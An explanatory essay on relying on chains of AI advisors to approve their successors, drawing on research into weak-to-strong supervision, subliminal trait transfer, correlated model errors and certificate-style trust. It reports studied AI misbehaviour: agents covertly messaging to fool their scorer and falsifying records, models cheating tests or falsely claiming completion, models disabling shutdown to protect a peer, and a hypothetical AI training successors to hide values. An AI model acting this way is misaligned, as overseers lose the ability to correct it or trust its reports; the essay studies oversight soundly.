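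Suppose Alice pays for the same newspaper twice and asks her agent to cancel the duplicate subscription. The agent passes the job to a helper, with a token that allows it to cancel either subscription but not both. The helper cancels the one that includes her archive access. Every signature is valid, and the agent and helper each have less authority than whoever delegated to them. A token naming the right subscription would have prevented the mistake, but someone would first have had to work out which one to cancel, which was the task Alice had delegated.

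## Chains of AI advisors: proposals and evidence

Alice's agent could have asked her which subscription to cancel. When she is asleep or knows less about a question than the agent does, the agent could instead consult an AI advisor, an AI system whose judgment people or other AIs defer to, including on whether to trust another AI. Several plans for keeping very capable AI safe rely on a chain of such advisors, each helping to train, test or approve the next.

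### An agent that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out what an agent gains by deferring to a mentor. Their agent learns from rewards in a world it does not understand at first. It has hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities with experience. At every step it does the following:

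1. It takes its most probable hypotheses about the world until they account for more than a set share, β, of its belief.
2. It looks for the plan with the best worst case under those hypotheses.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, drawn at random according to their probabilities.
4. If the mentor's estimate beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

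Cohen and Hutter assume that the true descriptions of the world and the mentor are among the agent's hypotheses. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the agent deleting a hospital's only copy of its records. One hypothesis matches reality until the deletion and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience cannot rule it out, because the deletion has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent takes this hypothesis into account, so every plan that deletes the records has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Its designers do not need to have thought of the deletion. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

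1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true hypothesis, and c is the probability of the zero-reward version divided by w. If c × w is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 gives 99 per cent.

No computer could run this agent in a complicated world, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations would keep some of its safety. The guarantee also depends on the mentor. If the mentor deletes the records even once, deletion has a precedent and the theorem no longer protects against it.

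The mentor only has to act well, which in Jøsang's terms requires functional trust. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who has to watch an agent and step in may not recognise a dangerous series of actions, even one the mentor would never take.

The mentor can be a person or any policy already known to be safe, so a well-tested AI could take the role when the agent's questions become too hard for people. If that AI later helps decide whether a stronger AI is fit to replace it, people also need referral trust in it.

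### Ways to build the chain

Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a chain in which a person stays involved at every step. The method is called iterated amplification and distillation:

1. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to several copies of the current AI. This is amplification.
2. Developers train a new AI to give the same answers on its own. This is distillation.
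3. Copies of the new AI replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

If the first AI imitates one person working alone, and each later AI imitates a person who consults five copies of the previous AI, then the second AI imitates a person with five assistants. The third imitates a person whose five assistants each have five of their own, 31 people in all, and the fifth imitates 781.

The chain starts from one person's judgment and the assumption that people can split hard questions into parts that others can answer separately. Each distillation must train an AI to reproduce the answers of the person and their helpers without giving it other motives. The supervisor should always be stronger than the AI it trains, because a person with five helpers can do more than one helper alone. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method in 2018 on simple algorithmic problems, with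 a program in place of the person.

A second proposal is bootstrapping, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a long-standing idea. People align a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps to align a more capable one, and so on. For this to work, people must be able to supervise the first model, and each model must teach the next what people want without passing on its own mistakes.

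Other researchers want AI to do the safety research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from April 2025, Joe Carlsmith says the key question is whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he expects experimental work to be easier to automate than conceptual work, because experiments give clearer feedback. AIs whose experimental work people had checked could then help with the conceptual problems. This chain starts from people's ability to evaluate research.

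Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan of this kind in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Its first step is to build agents that can do experimental safety work and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

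*How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay on replacing human safety researchers, suggests that AIs could check one another. It describes a varied group of AIs that imitate a human safety researcher and are likely to go wrong in slightly different ways. Each could look for faults in the others by testing their behaviour or examining their internal workings. The essay also describes an AI that plans to do months of safe work and defect only when people ask it to create its successor, and raises the possibility that other AIs could detect the plan.

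In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers the most complete handover, in which AIs would do almost all the work of building their successors, manage other dangers and make strategic decisions. Each generation would have to stay corrigible, meaning open to correction by people, and do good work even where nobody can effectively check it. It would also have to make its successor good at all of this, including judging the generation after that. In Maurer's logic of recommendations, ten generations of successors would require trust in the first AI at about the tenth level, far beyond the few levels Maurer thought reasonable.

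Under Greenblatt's plan, people would hand over both trust and decisions to AIs. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes relying on an AI's judgment from letting it act, since people can do either without the other. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over decisions as well as trust, on the grounds that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at deciding quickly.

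| Proposal | What the first link rests on | What each link must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a mentor | The mentor's own conduct | Nothing about a successor |
| Amplification and distillation | One person's judgment and skill at splitting questions | The new AI answers as the whole group would |
| Bootstrapping | People's supervision of the first model | The next model learns the task and not the mistakes |
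| Automated safety research | People's ability to evaluate research | The evidence that the next AI is safe is sound |
| Full deference | Evidence that the first AIs are not scheming and have good judgment | The successor is safe, competent and a good judge of its own successor |

### When a weak model supervises a strong one

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested one link of a bootstrapping chain by having small language models supervise larger ones. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

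(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the comparison model 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now far behind the best. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. When the smallest model supervised the largest, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to advising.

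Burns and colleagues also tested a chain, supervising the largest model through two models of intermediate size, each trained on the previous one's labels. This helped on chess puzzles, where the share recovered had dropped as the gap between supervisor and student widened. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences, where a wider gap had not lowered the share. Adding advisors seems to help when the jump in ability is too large, but not when the supervisor's labels fail to convey the task for some other reason.

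Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be better at imitating their supervisors' errors. The students had trained on text written by people, which may have made human-level ability unusually easy to draw out. The experiments measured task accuracy, so they do not show whether a student would deceive its supervisor.

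Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the design with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. The students averaged 75.1 per cent before training. They gained 7.4 points when trained on their supervisors' labels and 11.2 when trained on correct answers. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above the untrained students, so training on their labels closed about 46 per cent of the gap between the supervisors and students trained on correct answers. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy. A successor that closely resembles its advisor therefore has less to learn from it.

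### Traits that travel in unrelated data

An advisor that trains its successor may also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the trait and trained another model on the numbers. That model sometimes acquired the same trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

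Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved, so the student can acquire the trait even if the outputs have nothing to do with it.

Some later tests support the finding that the models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the open models OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the original Qwen. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a skill, counting letters. A teacher that counted correctly 97.6 per cent of the time answered unrelated instructions. A copy of its base model trained on those answers improved at counting letters, though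 it stayed far below the teacher. A Nemotron model, from a different family, did not improve.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker transfer between unrelated models too. They trained many small student models on number lists and counted how many became more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
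|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they retrained every weight, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

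Another of their experiments was closer to how an advisor might train its successor. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word. The teacher's preference still passed to the student. When both started as the same model, removing animal names from the calculation weakened the transfer but didn't end it.

Most of these traits are harmless preferences in small models, so the experiments do not show how easily a dangerous motive would pass between the strongest models. However, they show that filtering an advisor's training data is not enough to keep its traits out of its successor. The risk is greatest when the advisor and successor come from the same base model. Using the same base model is also the easiest way for a company to build a chain.

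### The same wrong answers

Plans for AIs to check one another depend on the checkers making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

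Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). The simplest version of the correction is

(observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If the two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, the result is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

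Shared errors distort an advisor's verdict on its successor. Suppose an advisor marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own, and is right on 80 of 100 questions. Its successor gets those 80 right and 15 more. The advisor marks the extra 15 wrong, so the successor scores between 80 and 85, depending on how many of the advisor's mistakes it repeats on the last 5. A worse model that gets only 70 of the 80 right but repeats the advisor's mistakes on the other 20 scores 90.

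Kim and colleagues found both effects in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

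Studies from 2026 found that shared errors sharply limit what a group can add:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.
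- *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that judged how events had turned out. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote of independent models would reach about 91 per cent, but this one fell short.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when they made rough numerical estimates.

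N estimates whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. With r = 0.591, 30 models are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.591, or about 1.7.

Using a better model does not stop copies of it from making the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had copies of a model infer their teammates' hidden traits, such as what a teammate wanted or which signals they used. The error rate was 32 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 per cent for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell only from 16 per cent to 9 per cent. If the copies had erred independently, those chances would have been 3.4 per cent and 0.15 per cent.

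Beaumaster and Schrater add that shared errors sometimes help. Suppose two AIs each err 20 per cent of the time. If a task fails when either errs, it fails 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with identical ones. If it fails only when both err, it fails 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and still 20 per cent with identical ones. When an advisor checks its successor, the successor's mistake does harm only if the advisor misses it. This is the second case, so the check is worthless if the two make identical errors.

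Mixing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which combining models reduced shared failures, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. It recommends measuring how often models fail together, and measuring again whenever one changes, because companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models.

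### Instances that were supposed to be separate

Separate copies can also communicate. METR, an independent evaluator, examined transcripts and messages from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and pursued large joint projects to fool the program that scored them. Some risked failing their own task by joining experiments because the results would help the others.

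These agents had reason to cooperate, since many had received tasks they could not complete honestly. AIs reviewing one another might have no such shared aim. But counting ten approvals from ten instances as ten separate judgments assumes that the instances could not confer, and at OpenAI the barrier between agents failed without anyone intending it.

The incident also shows how people come to rely on AI advisors. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so an AI that vouched for an agent after reading its transcript could have relied on a false record.

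### Good enough to improve the next

Supporters reply that the first AI does not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a Basin of Good Deference, a range of starting points from which each generation makes the next more trustworthy than itself. Laplace's formula for a chain of witnesses does not allow for this improvement, because each witness can only pass on or distort what they heard, while an AI advisor can also look for faults and repair them.

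Suppose, for example, that each generation of AI removes half the faults it inherits and adds one of its own. If the first generation has 10 faults, the next four have 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 on average, and the number settles at 2. A chain that starts with 14 faults also settles at 2. But if a generation with more than 15 faults has such poor judgment that it repairs none, a chain that starts with 16 gains a fault every generation. The first AI therefore has to have few enough faults to be below the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is for real systems.

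The evidence on shared errors weakens this reply. If each generation adds one fault, and one fault in five is undetectable by any model in the family, about ten such faults will accumulate over 50 generations, however well the models repair the rest. People or unrelated models might catch some of them, but people will find it harder as the systems become more capable.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. He tentatively estimates that AIs with a good start would have more than a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks if they had a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers. He adds that a rushed handover would pose huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better.

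Supporters can also point out that AI advisors are easier to test than human ones. Developers can give one model thousands of cases, repeat them with small changes, and test it again after every update. If an advisor passes all of 10,000 independent tests, more than any human expert could take, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind.

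That figure covers only cases like the ones in the test. Approving a successor is a rare decision, and an AI that intended to misuse it might recognise a test and behave well. Greenblatt's plan does not answer this objection, because it assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with AIs that behave differently when tested. Greenblatt recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, and no more capable than top human experts, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

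## Which security principles carry over to AI advisors, and which do not

Redwood Research considers a handover in which each AI would vouch for the next. Anyone who builds such a chain has to make the same decisions as the designers of browsers, PGP and security chips: what each link passes on, where the chain starts, how much harm a bad link can do, how it will be detected, and how trust ends.

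| System | What passes along the chain | Who picks the starting point | What limits a bad link | How a fault came to light | How trust ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Statements about who owns a key, and the right to make them | Browser makers | Path lengths and permitted names, where CAs use them | Chrome's stored keys exposed DigiNotar's false certificate | Browser makers removed DigiNotar |
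| PGP | Statements about who owns a key | Each user | Private ratings of introducers | Junk signatures broke users' software | GnuPG began discarding signatures from keyservers |
| Advogato | Shares of a limited supply of trust | The site's operators | Each account's capacity | A member doubted that "rms" was Richard Stallman | The account still had the top rank in December 2004 |
| SSH | Nothing, since Alice stores the key herself | Alice, at first contact | A false key affects one server | GitHub found its own leaked key | Users deleted the old key |
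| Remote attestation | Hashes of the software a machine loaded | Hardware makers | Registers that software can only extend | Researchers extracted signing keys | Intel issued new keys after Foreshadow |
| Delegated credentials | Permission to act | The resource's owner | Permissions that can only shrink | Tymshare's compiler overwrote billing records | Credentials expire, or issuers refuse to renew them |
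| AI advisors | Judgments about the next AI | The developer | No settled answer | Tests and human review, so far | Depends on people keeping the power to switch back |

Most people who exposed faults in certificates used evidence from outside the chain. Chrome compared DigiNotar's certificate with keys that Google had built into the browser, and a stranger calculated eMudhra's private keys from public certificates. Comodo was an exception, because it caught the false orders in its own system. The parties that withdrew trust were also independent of the chain. Mozilla could drop DigiNotar because Firefox worked without it.

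A chain of AI advisors has neither safeguard unless people build it in. If the advisors run the tests and write the safety reports, people learn about a fault only from the systems that may have it.

### What a signature check leaves open

Every correctly written browser reaches the same yes-or-no answer when it checks a signature, but no such procedure exists for judging advice. For example, one of the hard-to-supervise tasks in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is deciding what an honesty test result implies about how an AI would act when it could do serious harm. Developers cannot safely test that directly, so they have to infer it from indirect evidence.

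A certificate also asserts one narrow fact, such as that a key belongs to a bank. "This successor is safe to run our research" is a prediction about thousands of situations, many of which nobody has imagined. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses certificates for agents, notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates. The scheme in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by signing only what an agent produced and who delegated the work to it. Investigators can use these facts to trace an incident and revoke the right credentials, but the signatures do not guarantee anyone's conduct.

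An advisor can therefore stay within every formal limit and still give bad advice. It may also behave differently as its circumstances change. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, models appear to cheat more as tasks get harder. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the researcher Seth Herd calls good behaviour in a chatbot "very little evidence" about more capable systems that work more independently.

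### The principles in turn

| Principle | What it would mean for AI advisors | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Each approval covers one model and one job | Yes |
| Limited depth | People re-examine the chain after a set number of AI approvals | In part |
| Separate trust in judgment | An advisor may vouch only after tests of how well it judges other AIs | Yes |
| Public records that someone tests | Outsiders can read and rerun the evidence for each approval | In part |
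| Independent checks | Several unrelated examiners must agree | In part, but not among copies |
| Expiry | Each approval lapses unless someone renews it | Yes |
| Revocation | People can withdraw an approval and everything that rests on it | In part |
| Continuity | A good record counts towards the next version | No |
| Named starting point | People state whose judgment the chain begins with | Yes |

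### Scope and depth

The principle of limiting scope carries over to AI advisors because software can enforce the limits without judging anyone's advice. The rules have to be explicit because an agent can widen its own authority by calling a helper with different tools, as *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) explains. The paper's rules narrow the tools, budget and memory at each step. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies the idea behind name constraints to agents from different organisations. Each organisation's CA can certify agents only under that organisation's name, so an intruder who takes over one CA cannot create agents for the others.

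An approval for an AI advisor would cover one model doing one job. In *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform*, Lee hopes such scoped trust will be enough until AIs start to automate essential safety work. Under full deference, AIs do virtually everything, so there is no narrow scope left to enforce.

A depth limit would cap the number of approvals AIs can give before people must examine a model themselves again. Software can count signed approvals, but models also influence each other through training data, as when one model picked up another's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the other had generated. By the time the limit is reached, people may no longer understand the model well enough to judge it.

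Critics doubt that safety survives a long chain. In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one objector argues that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole. The essay's author concedes that the people at the start could not control the AIs at the end, but thinks trust can still hold if each AI makes sure that the next is not faking good behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that certifying each stage never certifies that a changing system will stay safe, and that adding AI supervisors does not solve the problem because they need checking too. This argument rules out a method that works for every system, but not good evidence about a particular one. Engineers can verify particular programs even though no method can verify them all.

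### Testing an advisor's judgment of other AIs

Developers can separate functional trust from referral trust more strictly than browser makers did, because they can test an advisor on models whose faults they planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and most were trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

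The agent's guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Its gains were modest on models trained on examples, and largely disappeared after stronger training against confession. An auditor's score therefore depends heavily on how the fault arose, and nobody knows how natural faults compare with planted ones. Today's best models would probably score higher than Haiku 4.5.

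*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies a similar distinction to successor AIs. Developers have to estimate whether the next AI is scheming. If that AI will also help assess the one after it, they must also estimate whether its research can be checked well enough for that purpose.

Checking a signature does not get harder when the signer is smarter than the person checking, but checking advice does. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, an essay critical of bootstrapping, argues that people who do not yet know how to align AI cannot trust a smarter AI to do it well. Its author guesses that the usual plans have a more than 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

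An advisor may also favour the AI it is judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight leading models that knew only about their past interactions with another AI. All eight acted to protect the other AI against their users' instructions, for example by putting deliberate errors in their answers or disabling a shutdown process. An advisor that behaved this way could report a failing successor as sound, though the experiments do not show how often this would happen.

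### Records and independent examiners

eMudhra's weak keys were public for about 18 months before one researcher found them in what shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, calls an afternoon. A public record helps only if somebody tests it. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, asks for monitoring of certificate logs that triggers repairs, and warns that attackers can use the same logs to find the most careless CAs. A public list of advisors' mistakes could likewise show an attacker which advisor to fool.

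Record-keeping is easy to carry over to AI advisors. *Right to History* (2026) applies the design of Certificate Transparency logs to AI agents' actions. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* adds a rule that both parties must sign each delegation, so someone who steals one agent's key cannot forge a link to a respected organisation.

Checking the record is much harder for advice than for certificates. A bank can recognise a certificate it never ordered, but an entry reading "successor approved" doesn't show whether the approval was a mistake. To find out, outsiders would have to rerun the advisor's tests, which requires access to models and data that companies may keep private.

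Tests also become less useful when developers train models to pass them. Commenters on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* worry that training a model against a detector of deception may only teach it to deceive better. One suggests using the detector only to reject models, then trying a different training method. Another replies that this slows the problem without removing it.

Extra examiners help only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 pairs, the models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The nine were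 equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and when they all agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

Retraining a model with a different random seed does not make its errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

Independent checks fail when copies of the same AI check each other, and work better when the examiners are of different kinds. Lee describes an experiment in which an automated auditor alone found one of three models that researchers had trained to sabotage, while the auditor and a person together found all three. Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

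### Expiry, revocation and continuity

Expiry carries over well because it works even if nobody notices a fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that certifications of AI companies' practices stay valid only while the assumptions behind them hold, and that a significant change should downgrade them or prompt a review. The expiry date also needs protection from tampering. The *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* prototype stores it outside the signed part of the certificate, so someone able to alter the certificate could extend it.

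Revocation works only if somebody notices the failure and can still act. DigiNotar could not stop Mozilla's update, but an AI advisor that runs a company's computers might be able to block its own removal, and models disabled shutdown processes in the peer-preservation tests. People may also have lost the skills or staff to take the work back. Redwood Research notes that recovery from a bad handover is more likely with less capable AIs, but does not consider this promising. Withdrawing approval from an advisor also does not undo what it taught its successors, so people would have to re-examine every model it trained or approved.

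Continuity does not carry over to AI advisors. An SSH program can treat an unchanged key as a sign that it has reached the same server. A hash can show that a model's weights are unchanged, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent's tools can change while its identity credential stays the same. A successor is a different model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes fewer restrictions for agents with a good reputation. That is reasonable for an unchanged agent, but a replacement model that inherited the reputation would have done nothing to earn it.

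In SSH, a thief with a server's old key can use it to vouch for a new one. *Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans* describes a hypothetical equivalent in AI. A tester objects to one of an AI's values, and the AI, which influences how its next version is trained, teaches that version to hide the value and to teach later versions to do the same. Thompson's altered compiler reproduced its secret password in new versions of itself in much the same way.

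### Where the chain starts

The plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* requires that the first agent is not scheming, and no later link in the chain can provide that assurance. People have to choose the starting point, as they do with a browser's root certificates. Stating which AI they chose lets others ask who examined it and what evidence they had.

The starting point for trust also includes the tools that built the AI. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a machine-learning model, and concludes that trusting a model means checking the origin of everything in the chain. A company can do this for its own agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), strangers can judge an agent only by its behaviour, and the agent can easily manipulate that impression. Agents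 do not yet have an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a widely trusted public service that checks identities.

### Advantages over certificate authorities

AI advisors are easier to check than CAs in some ways. Developers can test copies of an advisor on thousands of cases with known answers, but nobody can repeat eMudhra's key ceremony a thousand times to measure how often it fails. Developers can also save each version of an advisor and later restore it exactly, whereas nobody could restore DigiNotar to its state before the intrusion.

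AI researchers can also try to reduce faults that they can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Every problem already had a test, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody can yet measure.

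Developers can also look inside an advisor, whereas browser makers have no comparable way to examine the intentions of a CA's staff. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* notes that a rigged compiler could also rig the tools people use to inspect programs, but that an AI will not be able to hide its weights this way for the foreseeable future. The weights are still harder to understand than to read. In *AuditBench*, five tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models, and made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples.

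### Four advisors and a successor

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to check prescriptions. Pharmacists tested Advisor 1 themselves. Advisor 1 approved Advisor 2 as its replacement, Advisor 2 approved Advisor 3, and Advisor 3 approved Advisor 4, which now vouches for a more capable successor. If each of these five judgments has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is about 77 per cent. The principles would catch different failures:

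- Narrow scope: Advisor 4 recommends that the successor also order drugs from suppliers. The ordering system refuses, because the approval covers only checking prescriptions.
- Limited depth: the hospital allows three AI approvals in a row. Advisor 4's would be the fourth, so pharmacists must examine the successor themselves and may notice a gradual decline that each advisor thought too small to matter.
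- Separate trust in judgment: the hospital gives Advisor 4 ten prescription checkers with planted faults, and it passes six of them. It checks prescriptions well but judges other checkers badly.
- Public records that someone tests: an outside team reruns Advisor 2's tests of Advisor 3 and finds that Advisor 3 had seen the answers in training.
- Independent checks: all four advisors come from one base model and confuse two drugs with similar names. A rival company's model does not.
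- Expiry: the approval was sound in spring, but by autumn the hospital uses new drugs. The approval lapses and the successor needs new tests.
- Revocation: the hospital learns that somebody tampered with Advisor 2. It withdraws every later model and returns to Advisor 1, which works only if it kept a copy and its pharmacists can cover what Advisor 1 does not know.
- Continuity: a hash reveals that somebody replaced the successor's weights after Advisor 4 examined it. A matching hash would give the successor no credit for Advisor 4's record.
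- Named starting point: staff trace the approvals back to the first tests and find that these included no children, a gap that every later advisor inherited.

None of these checks would catch a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the published trials of a drug overstated the safe dose for patients with weak kidneys. The four advisors, the successor, the rival model and the pharmacists all learned from those trials, so the successor passes every check and recommends the harmful dose.

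The hospital could still discover the error from its patients' results and correct the dose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that developers of very capable AI may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead them to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.
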